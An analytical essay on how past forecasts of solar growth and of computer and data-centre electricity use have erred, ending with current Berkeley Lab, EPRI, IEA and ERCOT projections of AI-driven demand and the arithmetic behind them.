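The IEA expects 547 GW of solar additions in 2026, 14% less than in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. BloombergNEF forecast 649 GW as late as August, then cut this to 556 GW in November. Nothing suggests that panels have become harder to make, and Øvrebø gives China as the main reason for the fall. New rules there make solar and wind producers sell on the open market, at far lower prices than they used to get, and BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall by 37%. Several other large markets are close to saturation. Solar plants in a region all produce most around midday, so each new one lowers the price that the others receive, and operators sometimes have to switch plants off to avoid overloading the grid.

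If the IEA's latest figure for 2026 is right, extrapolating 30% growth from 2025 would have produced a forecast of 824 GW, about 50% too high. A forecast of no change, 634 GW, would have been 16% too high. The IEA had expected a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, which was the right direction but too mild. It now expects 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. The IEA's past underestimates came from years when solar power was a small part of most grids, so they may not justify raising these forecasts.

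Analysts often describe a technology's growth with an S-curve, which is almost exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Early data provide very little information about where that ceiling is. For example, suppose two technologies each sell 10 units a year, with sales initially growing by about 35% a year, but annual sales of one have a ceiling of 1,000 units and those of the other 10,000. After five years their annual sales are 43 and 45 units, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. After 20 years they are about 800 and 2,900.

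Real growth is also less smooth than an S-curve. Jessica Jewell, Avi Jakhmola and their colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology studied wind and solar power in more than 200 countries and found long periods of fairly steady expansion broken by sudden spurts, often after a change in policy (North American Clean Energy's *Computational "Time Machine" Shows Solar and Wind On Track for 2°C Target*). Forecasters will probably overestimate growth if they fit a curve during a spurt and underestimate it if they fit one just before. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, finds biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves and proposes starting from the growth patterns of earlier technologies instead of relying on the new one's short record.

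## Forecasts of computer and data-centre electricity before the AI boom

Solar forecasters underestimated how fast panels would get cheaper. Early forecasters of computers' electricity use similarly underestimated how fast computers would become more efficient, so their forecasts were too high. By 2016, forecasters had learned to expect efficiency gains, but they forecast too little growth.

### The 1999 claim about the internet

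In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in Forbes magazine that the internet used about 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity. Adding computers and chips that were not online brought the share to 13%, and they thought it reasonable to project that computing would take half of the grid's output within a decade. The estimate came from a report that Mills wrote for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by coal-burning utilities. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed.

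Mills multiplied the number of devices by their power and hours of use. Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, went through the estimate line by line with his colleagues. The table shows their results, from *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999).

| Equipment | Mills (TWh) | Corrected (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each, not 250 kW |
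| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Fewer machines, 0.3 kW each, not 1.5 kW |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Much less power per exchange |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W each, not 1,000 W |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 W each, not 1,000 W |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | A fifth as much per PC |
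| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Mills's biggest error was to count every computer costing more than $350,000 as a mainframe but assign each one the power draw of a supercomputer. The IBM mainframe his report cited had a maximum rating of 6.4 kW, and most electronic equipment draws only a third to a half of its rating. Koomey and colleagues started from half the rating, 3.2 kW, multiplied it by four to allow for peripheral equipment and added 50% for cooling, which gives 19.2 kW per mainframe.

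Mills used the number of web sites as the number of web servers, although one server can host dozens of sites. Koomey and colleagues assumed five sites per server and a fifth of Mills's figure for power per server, which together reduced the estimate by a factor of 25.

The memo was a preliminary check, and its figure of five sites per server was a guess. But a full inventory the next year supported the memo. Koomey (2000), *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, estimates that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of American electricity, compared with Mills's 13%. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little later reached similar conclusions.

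Mills defended his number before Congress as a ballpark estimate. He argued that most internet equipment was hidden in an "other" category of commercial electricity use in official statistics, which exceeded 300 TWh. Koomey replied that nearly two thirds of that category was an accounting adjustment unrelated to computers. National electricity sales didn't fit Mills's account either. They grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1% a year afterwards, as internet use took off. Koomey accepted that proving this from national totals would take several more years of data, since growth in other uses could have slowed at the same time.

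The forecast that computing would take half of all electricity had much less support than the 8% figure. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002), in *Sorry, Wrong Number*, found no analysis of future equipment in Mills's published work and tested the forecast with simple arithmetic. Mills expected total electricity use to grow by 3 to 4% a year. At 3.5%, it would be 46% higher after 11 years. For computing's share to rise from 13% to half, its electricity use would have to increase more than fivefold and all other use would have to fall by more than 15%. EIA, meanwhile, was projecting that the number of households would grow by 12% and industrial output by 32%.

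Data centres used between 1.7 and 2.2% of American electricity in 2010, according to Koomey's *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*. That figure excludes PCs, but the forecast was still far too high. Even in 2024, all computing used only about 6% of the world's electricity (Koomey 2026, *New report out today*).

The claim nevertheless spread quickly. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, printed the 13% figure in its magazine and added that the share might reach 50% by 2020. USA Today then cited the institute. Reports from five investment banks repeated the numbers, and two publications attributed them to EIA, although the head of EIA had told Congress that Mills's estimate was much too high. The magazine, newspaper and bank reports were all repeating a single estimate. Koomey knew of a large generator manufacturer that considered changing its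 strategy because of the expected growth, until the measured data made it more cautious.

It is harder to say how much overbuilding the claim caused. Independent power companies lost billions of dollars in the early 2000s, and many went bankrupt when demand fell short of their expectations. But Ross (2026), in *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu?*, points out that new competition rules had also encouraged investors to build gas plants. California's 2000–01 power crisis also made claims of soaring demand easier to believe.

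### The 2007 report to Congress

The next prominent forecast was much more careful. Congress asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study data centres, and the agency gave the work to a team led by Berkeley Lab. In *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) estimated how many servers, disk drives and network ports were in use, multiplied each count by the annual electricity use per device, and added an allowance for cooling and power losses. They found that American data centres used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice the 2000 total.

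They projected that if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, use would nearly double to more than 100 TWh by 2011. Peak load would rise from 7 to 12 GW, the equivalent of ten more power plants. The 7 GW is the average load for 2006, so the calculation treats the load as constant. They also calculated a higher baseline with no further efficiency gains and three lower scenarios with additional gains. Adopting the best existing practices more widely would save 60 TWh in 2011 and bring use below its 2006 level.

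Actual use in 2011 was about 68 TWh, judging by Berkeley Lab's later estimates, so the projection was almost 50% too high. Koomey attributes the shortfall mainly to a smaller installed base of servers than expected, and less to the efficiency improvements that the 2007 report anticipated. Such estimates relied on forecasts by the market research firm IDC, which expected the number of servers to grow much faster. According to *Recession's silver lining* in Cabling Installation & Maintenance, growth in the installed base had already slowed by early 2007, partly because of virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several. The financial crisis then cut purchases further.

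Virtualisation somewhat blurs the distinction between fewer servers and better efficiency. A company that uses it to run ten applications on two machines buys fewer servers and also needs less electricity for the same work. Brown and colleagues had assumed some virtualisation, but less than occurred.

The forecast may also have been wrong partly because people acted on it. It led the EPA to set up Energy Star programmes for data centres and their equipment, and it gave operators a reason to look at their electricity bills. This effect was probably smaller than the recession's, but forecasters of data-centre demand should still expect it, because operators can react to a forecast.

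Even past growth was uncertain. In 2011, Koomey estimated that American data centres' electricity use had risen by about 36% from 2005 to 2010. Berkeley Lab's 2016 estimate for the same period was 24%.

### Scenarios for the world in 2030

Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, who worked for Huawei in Sweden, looked further ahead and at the whole world. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) gave three scenarios for 2030. Data centres had used about 1% of the world's electricity in 2010, and the scenarios put their 2030 share at 3–13%. In the middle scenario they would use 2,967 TWh, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Andrae and Edler expected efficiency to improve, but not enough to offset growth in data traffic of about 25% a year.

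*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet and his colleagues, gave a very different account of the recent past. They modelled the world's stock of equipment in detail and estimated that data centres used 193 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same period, compute instances, a measure of the applications running on servers, rose by about 550%.

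The two trends can be put into one equation:

growth in electricity use = (1 + growth in computing) × (1 − fall in energy per unit) − 1

A rise of 550% in eight years is about 26% a year. Energy per instance fell by about 20% a year, and 1.26 × 0.80 is just over 1, so electricity use hardly grew. If energy per instance had fallen by 10% a year instead, electricity use would have nearly tripled. As with demand for OPEC's oil in the 1980s, a modest error in either trend can make the forecast badly wrong.

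This seems to be what went wrong in the middle scenario. Smooth growth from 193 TWh in 2010 to 2,967 TWh in 2030 would have reached about 575 TWh in 2018, 2.8 times Masanet and colleagues' estimate. The comparison is rough because a scenario can put more of its growth in the later years. Traffic growth of 25% a year was close to the actual growth in compute instances, although the two measure different things. But the smooth path implies that energy per unit of traffic would fall by only about 8% a year. Andrae and Edler were probably about right on demand and much too pessimistic about efficiency.

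Masanet and colleagues' figures are also estimates, and other researchers have higher ones. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* lists 350 to 500 TWh for 2021 from Hintemann and Hinterholzer, and 240 to 340 TWh for 2022 from the IEA. Both ranges can be right only if use fell between those years, so the methods must differ. These estimates make it less certain how flat electricity use was in the 2010s, but even the highest figure is far below the smooth path, which reaches about 870 TWh in 2021.

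It is too early to check the scenarios for 2030. Koomey put data centres' share of world electricity at about 1.5% in 2024. That share would have to grow fivefold in six years to reach the middle scenario's 7.5%, but only double to reach the low scenario's 3%. Andrae has since lowered his forecasts, according to Data Center Dynamics, which found people still quoting shares of 8% and even 20% in 2021. In a later paper, *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, he criticised other studies for overestimating future power savings and assuming that chips would keep improving as they had in the past, a warning that now looks more accurate than his original forecasts.

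### How efficiency kept electricity use flat

Several changes reduced the energy per unit of computing at the same time. One was virtualisation. A hypothetical company has ten servers, each busy 10% of the time, which draw half their maximum power when idle. Each averages 55% of its maximum (50% plus a tenth of the remaining 50%), so the ten together draw as much as 5.5 servers at full power. If virtualisation lets the company move the work to two of these servers, each busy half the time, each averages 75% and the total falls to 1.5, which is 73% less electricity for the same work.

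Manufacturers also reduced idle power. If the ten original servers drew 20% of their maximum when idle, they would use 2.8 units instead of 5.5. After virtualisation, the same improvement saves only 0.3 units, because the servers spend less time idle. A forecaster who added the separate savings from virtualisation and lower idle power would count part of the reduction twice.

Cooling improved as well. In 2006, cooling and power equipment used half of American data centres' electricity, a PUE of 2. Smith and colleagues put the average for sites with AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024. Going from 2 to 1.145 cuts total electricity use by 43% for the same computing equipment, while a further reduction to 1, the theoretical minimum, would save less than 13%.

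Large cloud companies made these improvements fastest, so moving work to them from other companies' own server rooms also saved electricity. Koomey notes in *Surprise!* that nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to very large data centres, which keep their machines busier and so need fewer of them. But a company can make this move only once, and the savings from virtualisation and cooling are also limited, because a server can't be more than 100% busy and PUE can't fall below 1.

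Better chips are the main source of savings that can continue for longer, but their efficiency is improving more slowly than it used to. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) reports that the computing a processor could do per unit of energy at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years (54% a year) until 2000 and about every 2.6 years (31% a year) afterwards. When the one-time savings run out, computing that grows by more than 31% a year will use more electricity each year, unless software or specialised chips make up the difference. Koomey and colleagues see a lot of room for such improvements, and cite a hand-picked example of a matrix multiplication that could run 60,000 times more efficiently with better software and hardware.

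### The 2016 projection and AI servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2016) reported that American data centres' electricity use had levelled off from 2010, after rising rapidly for more than a decade. They used 70 TWh in 2014, and the laboratory projected that they would use 73 TWh in 2020, even though it expected them to have 40% more servers in 2020 than in 2010.

The projected level was still close to estimated use several years later. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put use at 76 TWh in 2018, only a few TWh above the projected path. But they also revised their estimate for 2014–2016 down to about 60 TWh, so the flat period had ended by 2017. The projection was close in 2018 partly because its starting point was too high.

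Koomey puts data centres' share of American electricity in 2020 at about 2%. Because that share is rounded, they could have used up to about 95 TWh, so the projection was at most about a quarter too low in its final year. Extending the 2016 trend to 2023 would have given about 75 TWh, less than half of the 176 TWh that data centres used that year.

Shehabi and colleagues trace the change to 2017, when the number of servers began to grow faster and servers with GPUs for AI became numerous enough to affect the total. These machines draw far more power than ordinary servers: Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, as much as 34 of the web servers in Koomey's 1999 memo. The AI servers also did new work. Virtualisation saves electricity when a company switches off the machines it no longer needs, but a company that adds a cluster to train AI models has no old cluster to switch off.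 Training servers also have little idle time to eliminate if they are already busy about 80% of the time, as Smith and colleagues assume.

AI chips became more efficient, but developers used the gains to train bigger models. Koomey and colleagues write that researchers put all the gains back into performance, so electricity use rose. In the first years of the boom, companies bought every AI server they could get and gave little weight to efficiency.

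Extrapolating efficiency gains without allowing for new uses was thus as misleading as extrapolating use without efficiency gains. A model that counts every type of equipment is good for finding errors like those of Mills, but it can only count equipment that already exists in noticeable numbers, which AI servers did not in 2016. Before the boom, AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020), which discussed Masanet and colleagues' results, warned that AI might speed up growth in demand. An alternative scenario with a large new category of server would have been more useful to planners than a more precise count of existing servers.

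Koomey and colleagues think the earlier pattern could repeat. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled from 2000 to 2005, then the industry focused on efficiency and growth slowed. They see AI companies focusing on efficiency too, now that power and chips are scarce. Nvidia paid for their report, and Koomey also has funding from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but the industry of 2005 could still halve its cooling overhead and switch off idle servers, whereas AI companies will have to find most of their savings in chips and software.

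### The rebound effect

Efficiency can also increase demand for computing. A device that needs less energy is cheaper to run, so people use it more, and part of the expected saving disappears. Economists call this the rebound effect. If electricity per computation halves and people respond by doing 30% more computing, electricity use falls by 35% instead of 50%, so the rebound is 30% of the expected saving. If they did 150% more computing, electricity use would rise by 25%. A rebound large enough to raise total use is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

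Energy is only one of the costs of computing, so Koomey and colleagues reject some commentators' conclusion that more efficient computers always lead to higher electricity use. At a rent of $2.40 an hour and an electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour, electricity accounts for about 3% of the cost of using an H100. Halving the chip's power draw would make an hour's use about 1.6% cheaper. Even with a price elasticity of 2, customers would use only about 3% more computing, and nearly all of the electricity saving would remain.

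If a new chip halves both the total cost and the electricity per computation, total electricity use can rise or fall, depending on how much more computing people want when it gets cheaper. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, computing quadruples and electricity use doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, computing grows by about 41% and electricity use falls by 29%. Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI.

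The calculation changes again when power is scarce. If chips become twice as efficient, a company with a 100 MW grid connection and more customers than it can serve will install twice as many of them. Its electricity use stays at 100 MW, so the rebound is 100%, even if electricity is a small part of its costs. Efficiency gains would reduce the load only once the company had more power than it could profitably use.

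## National estimates of data-centre electricity since 2024

American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update. In the update's reference case, Smith and colleagues project 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of national use. Comparing the update with the laboratory's December 2024 report gives an early check on how well forecasters are accounting for AI servers.

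### From chip shipments to electricity use

Smith and colleagues build up their estimate in five steps:

1. They start with data from IDC, which counted just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024 and expects 19 million in 2030. GPUs made up 73% of the 2024 total. The rest were custom chips, such as those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.
2. They divide the chips among servers of different sizes, most of which hold between two and eight. This gives 1.5 million accelerated servers shipped in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.
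3. They add up the shipments of the last five years to get the installed base, which grows from about 4 million AI servers in 2024 to nearly 19 million in 2030.
4. They estimate each server's average power from its power when working, its power when idle and its utilisation. Idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. Training servers are busy 80% of the time, but inference servers only 20% by 2030, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours.
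5. They add storage and network equipment and multiply by PUE. The national average PUE falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030, as more of the equipment goes into AI sites with efficient liquid cooling.

In 2030, AI servers account for 55% of the total, or about 357 TWh. That works out at an average of 2.1 kW per server.

In the model, accelerated servers last exactly five years, so every one running in 2030 must have shipped between 2026 and 2030. Smith and colleagues' data ended in November 2025, before any of those servers had shipped. Chip analysts know about customers' orders only six months to two years ahead. The 2030 figure therefore depends mainly on a forecast of chip sales, however detailed the model is.

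### Checking the December 2024 report

The new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range in the December 2024 report. Smith and colleagues put growth in 2024 at 14%, which implies about 168 TWh in 2023, compared with 176 TWh in the earlier edition. The figures changed partly because market analysts have lowered their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024.

The laboratory also changed its assumption about inference servers. The earlier report assumed that they ran at 40% utilisation, but industry experts then told the laboratory that the real figure was probably much lower. If an idle server draws 20% of its rated power, cutting its assumed utilisation from 40% to 20% lowers its estimated average power from 52% to 36% of the rating. The estimate of its electricity use therefore falls by nearly a third, even though the server runs as it did before.

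Scoring these forecasts is harder than scoring EIA's projections of electricity sales, which utilities meter and bill. No one adds up the meter readings of all American data centres, so the "actual" figures come from the same kind of model as the forecasts. Estimates for 2023 from different organisations range from about 150 to 200 TWh. If two editions of a report both use the wrong figure for idle power, the error will affect both the estimates of past use and the projections, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

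For 2028, the new reference value of 464 TWh is close to the middle of the earlier range of 325 to 580 TWh. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Smith and colleagues changed several inputs whose effects roughly cancelled out. Fewer GPUs and less busy inference servers lowered the estimate, while more powerful chips, a 20% higher forecast of total server shipments in 2028 and the addition of custom chips raised it. The changes could easily have all moved the estimate in the same direction.

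The projected growth is also steeper than before, because it starts from a lower level and ends at about the same one. To reach 464 TWh in 2028, electricity use would have to grow by almost 25% a year from 2024. Smith and colleagues estimate that it grew 22% in 2025, based partly on projected data, and expect growth of 29% in 2026.

### What the alternative cases change

The table shows how much each alternative assumption changes the result for 2030.

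| Case | Change from the reference case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 649 | |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 | −11% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilisation of 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +21% |
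| Lowest values together | Also lower training utilisation | 521 | −20% |
| Highest values together | Also longer chip life and higher training utilisation | 843 | +30% |

Idle power matters a lot because inference servers are idle most of the time. Some industry experts thought idle power could reach 50% of rated power at sites that keep servers ready to answer quickly, while a hardware architect at a large chip company supported the original 20%. Smith and colleagues use 30% in their high case, which puts an inference server's average power at about 51% of its rating. With the 50% idle power some experts suggested and 20% utilisation, the average would be 60%, which is above the high case.

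Electricity use is lower in the case with shorter chip lives because Smith and colleagues keep chip shipments the same, reasoning that buyers already allow for how long chips last. If operators bought extra chips to replace those that failed early, electricity use would fall by less.

The reference case probably overestimates the number of custom chips in the United States. IDC has only a worldwide figure for them, so Smith and colleagues assume that they all go to the United States, although Google also rents out its chips from sites in Europe and Asia. The case with 15% fewer accelerators partly allows for this.

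The full range of 521 to 843 TWh is a stress test, not a prediction interval. It is probably generous, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, but a technical breakthrough, a market change or a shortage of grid power could take electricity use outside it. The reference case requires an average of 17.4 GW of new grid connections a year from 2024 to 2030, and the model does not check whether grid operators can provide them.

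The range is also proportionally narrower than the earlier report's, even though it covers a later year. Its top is 1.6 times its bottom, compared with 1.8 times for the earlier 2028 range. Smith and colleagues no longer vary PUE or the power that busy AI servers draw, because they now have reliable measurements or simulations of both. That is reasonable for existing equipment, but most servers running in 2030 will be newer models. EIA's scenarios also varied a few known inputs, and most outcomes fell outside their range.

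### Counting projects instead of chips

*Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of American electricity in 2030, or roughly 390 to 800 TWh, up from 4 to 5% today. The range spans low, medium and high scenarios based on state-level data about facilities that are operating, under construction or announced.

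These percentages are hard to compare with Berkeley Lab's because the two sources use different totals for national electricity use. If 390 TWh is 9% of national use, the total is about 4,300 TWh, while Smith and colleagues use a NERC forecast that implies about 5,500 TWh. As a share of the institute's totals, Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 14 or 15% instead of 11.8%.

A list of projects shows where the load will appear, which chip shipment data can't. It can also show how developers respond to shortages of power and land. Wilson and colleagues report new capacity outside the main data-centre markets, which they take as a sign that developers are giving more weight to the availability of power and land.

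Developers often approach several utilities before choosing a site, so the same project can be counted more than once, as Koomey and colleagues warned in a February 2025 report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the size, timing and even completion of announced projects as highly uncertain.

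Lists of announced projects can also be too short. Xie and colleagues note that large AI data centres often take only 12 to 24 months to appear, so many of those that open in 2030 may not have been listed in early 2026. A forecaster who discounts the announced projects without allowing for later ones could underestimate demand.

The two methods are useful checks on each other because chip forecasters can overlook a shortage of sites, while people who count sites can overlook a shortage of chips. Berkeley Lab's reference value is well inside the institute's range, but the top of that range is twice the bottom, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate.

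### The IEA's global projections

In April 2025, the IEA estimated that the world's data centres had used 415 TWh in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh by 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put use at 485 TWh in 2025 and raised the 2030 projection by only 5 TWh, to 950 TWh. In November 2026, the agency still warned that demand could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

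The 2025 projection was close in its first year. Growth at a constant rate from 415 to 945 TWh would have meant about 476 TWh in 2025, 2% below the later estimate. But that estimate is also the IEA's, so the comparison has the same weakness as Berkeley Lab's.

The IEA's projection for 2030 hardly changed even though investment rose sharply. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and the IEA expected a further 75% increase in 2026. It attributes the small change in its projection to bottlenecks, including a shortage of memory for AI chips that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Developers must also wait for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Some are building their own gas plants, and the agency expects 15 to 27 GW of these to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Part of the projected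 electricity use will therefore not appear as grid load.

*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) presents the IEA's projection that electricity use will triple by 2030 at data centres built for AI and rise by 40% at conventional ones. Combined with the agency's totals, these growth rates imply that AI data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030.

The IEA's projection that AI data centres' electricity use will triple between 2025 and 2030 implies growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% it reports for 2025. Their use rose by about 56 TWh in 2025 and would rise by an average of 68 TWh a year until 2030. This looks uncomfortably like the nearly flat annual additions in the agency's solar projections. The IEA has a better reason than it had for solar, because it can point to specific shortages. But if AI data centres' electricity use grew by 50% a year for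 two more years, it would reach about 380 TWh in 2027, three quarters of the IEA's projection for 2030.

The projection also depends on people finding much more energy-intensive uses for AI. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use. Agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Kauf infers rapid growth in such uses from the level of investment and the projected electricity use. This is a reasonable inference about what investors expect, but it isn't independent evidence that the demand will appear.

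The IEA's global figure is difficult to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's American one. If data centres use 950 TWh worldwide in 2030 and 649 TWh in the United States, the rest of the world uses only about 300 TWh, up from about 220 TWh in 2024. Data centres outside the United States would then grow by only 5% a year, while American ones grew by more than 22%. The IEA's projection for the United States, made in early 2025, was about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues say the two methods are broadly similar and attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. Berkeley Lab had newer data, but it also assigned all the world's custom chips to the United States.

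### The sceptical view of early 2025

In February 2025, Koomey and colleagues found no sign of explosive growth in national electricity use, which had grown by about 0.3% a year from 2014 to 2023 and had fallen slightly in 2023. They also pointed out that utilities' forecasts had typically been too high.

That description was accurate but soon out of date. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centres' electricity use grew by about 42 TWh in 2025, which is 1% of the national total. As a share of that total, this is three times the yearly growth from all uses combined in the previous decade. Koomey and colleagues had cautioned that reliable analysis in this field always lags behind events.

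For their upper bound in 2030, they used the highest scenario that the Electric Power Research Institute had published in May 2024, in which data centres use about 8% of American electricity. Even the institute's low scenario is now 9%, and the low end of Berkeley Lab's range is 9.5%. Few forecasters would now treat 8% as a ceiling, although the comparison is rough because the percentages refer to different national totals, and 2030 is still several years away.

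Koomey and colleagues' doubts about sustained rapid growth have held up better. Data centres' electricity use grew by about 16% a year from 2000 to 2005, and Koomey and colleagues thought that growth at or above that rate was unlikely to last very long in a much larger industry. Electricity use grew by 17% worldwide and an estimated 22% in the United States in 2025, but one year of such growth does not contradict their view. The IEA's projection, which implies average growth of 14% a year from 2025 to 2030, is consistent with it, but Berkeley Lab's reference case is not.

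They also expected efficiency to improve, and mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a model reportedly much cheaper to develop and run than its rivals. AI did become far more efficient, judging by the IEA's figures for energy per task, but total electricity use still rose because people used AI more and for more demanding tasks.

Their claim that other sources of demand would matter more than data centres still looks right. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, data centres account for a third of the growth in American electricity use from 2024 to 2030. Data centres' share of global growth is much smaller. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* estimates that electricity use grew by 3% in 2025, or about 830 TWh, to 28,600 TWh. Data centres contributed about 70 TWh of that increase, or 8%.

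### Bias or new information

From one edition to the next, forecasts for the same year have not risen as consistently as news coverage can suggest. Berkeley Lab's published range, for example, went from 325–580 TWh to 521–843 TWh, but the first range is for 2028 and the second is for 2030.

| Published | Forecaster | Original figure | Latest figure for the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | IEA, world | About 560 TWh in 2025 | 485 TWh |
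| May 2024 | Electric Power Research Institute, US | Up to about 8% of electricity in 2030 | 9–17% |
| December 2024 | Berkeley Lab, US | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 464 TWh |
| April 2025 | IEA, world | 945 TWh in 2030 | 950 TWh |

The figure in the first row is approximate. Koomey and colleagues report that the IEA projected in January 2024 that data-centre electricity use would grow by 18% a year from 2022 to 2026. Applying that rate to the agency's estimate for 2022 at the time, about 340 TWh, gives 560 TWh in 2025, which was 15% too high.

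Only the Electric Power Research Institute has made a large upward revision. Its new range for 2030 is 60% above its previous scenarios, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the faster pace of development. At least part of the increase must reflect new information, because developers have started many more projects.

A forecast based on project lists could also contain a new bias if the realisation rate, the share of listed capacity that developers build, changes. Suppose listed capacity doubles, but the realisation rate falls from 50% to 35% because more of the new projects are speculative. The capacity built then rises by only 40%, and a forecast that still assumed 50% would be about 43% too high.

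A longer series of revisions would help separate the two explanations. Seven cuts in a row revealed the bias of the Pacific Northwest's utilities, but a single upward revision could easily be chance. If the institute raises its figures for 2030 in each of its next few editions, its forecasts probably take in new information too slowly. Until then, the record doesn't justify adding a standard correction to any of these forecasts.

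## Grid forecasts built from connection requests

Many utilities and grid operators forecast data-centre load from the connection requests that developers send them, a rougher list than the Electric Power Research Institute's. Each request names a site, an amount of power and a starting date. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator published a forecast based on such requests, in which peak load would more than quadruple by 2032. It warned the same day that the forecast was probably too high.

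### How a request becomes forecast load

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, builds its long-term forecast in two parts. According to ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), statistical models project ordinary demand from the weather, the calendar and expected growth in jobs, housing and population. These models work poorly for data centres, because a single site can draw as much power as a city. For big customers, ERCOT (2026) asks each utility what it expects to connect, then adds that demand to the statistical forecast. It counts a site of 75 MW or more as a large load and one of 25 to 75 MW as a medium load.

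The utilities' answers can be too high for several reasons. Koomey and colleagues warned about duplicate applications. If a developer applies to three utilities for one project, two of them report a customer they will never serve. Other projects fail because the developer can't get a tenant, a loan or a permit. Those that open are often late, and they may never draw all the power requested, since a developer has reason to request enough for the last phase of a site plus a margin.

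Suppose utilities hold requests for 100 GW:

- Developers have filed each project three times, which leaves 33 GW of separate projects.
- They build half of these, or 17 GW.
- The finished sites draw 70% of the power requested, or 12 GW.

The realisation rate is then 12%. Modest changes in the assumptions alter the result a great deal, so the total of the requests alone is a poor guide to the load. With two filings per project, 70% of projects built and 80% of the power drawn, the same 100 GW of requests yields 28 GW of load. With four filings, 30% built and 60% drawn, it yields 4.5 GW.

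Forecasters can also easily discount for duplicate requests twice. If a utility's records show that one request in six leads to a data centre, that rate already reflects the duplicates, because two of the three requests filed for each project were bound to fail. A forecaster who then divided by three to remove duplicates would get 4 GW instead of 12.

Delays can cause large errors even if developers cancel nothing. Texas RE's *NERC and ERCOT Reliability Reports* (2026), from the body that monitors grid reliability in Texas, lists the large loads that utilities had added to ERCOT's 2025 forecast. These loads total 7.6 GW by summer 2026, 16.1 GW by 2027, 38.4 GW by 2029 and 47.8 GW by 2030. If every project arrived exactly a year late, the forecast of these loads would be 111% too high for 2027 and 25% too high for 2030. The error is larger for 2027 because the total grows by a larger percentage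 from 2026 to 2027 than from 2029 to 2030.

### The Texas forecast for 2032

ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak load at 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032. The record at the time was 85,508 MW, set in August 2023. The forecast therefore implies that peak load will grow by 282 GW by 2032, nearly twice the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues project for all American data centres in 2030 in their reference case. The Texas figure covers a longer period and includes cryptocurrency mines, factories and oil and gas sites, so the two are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to see how both could be right.

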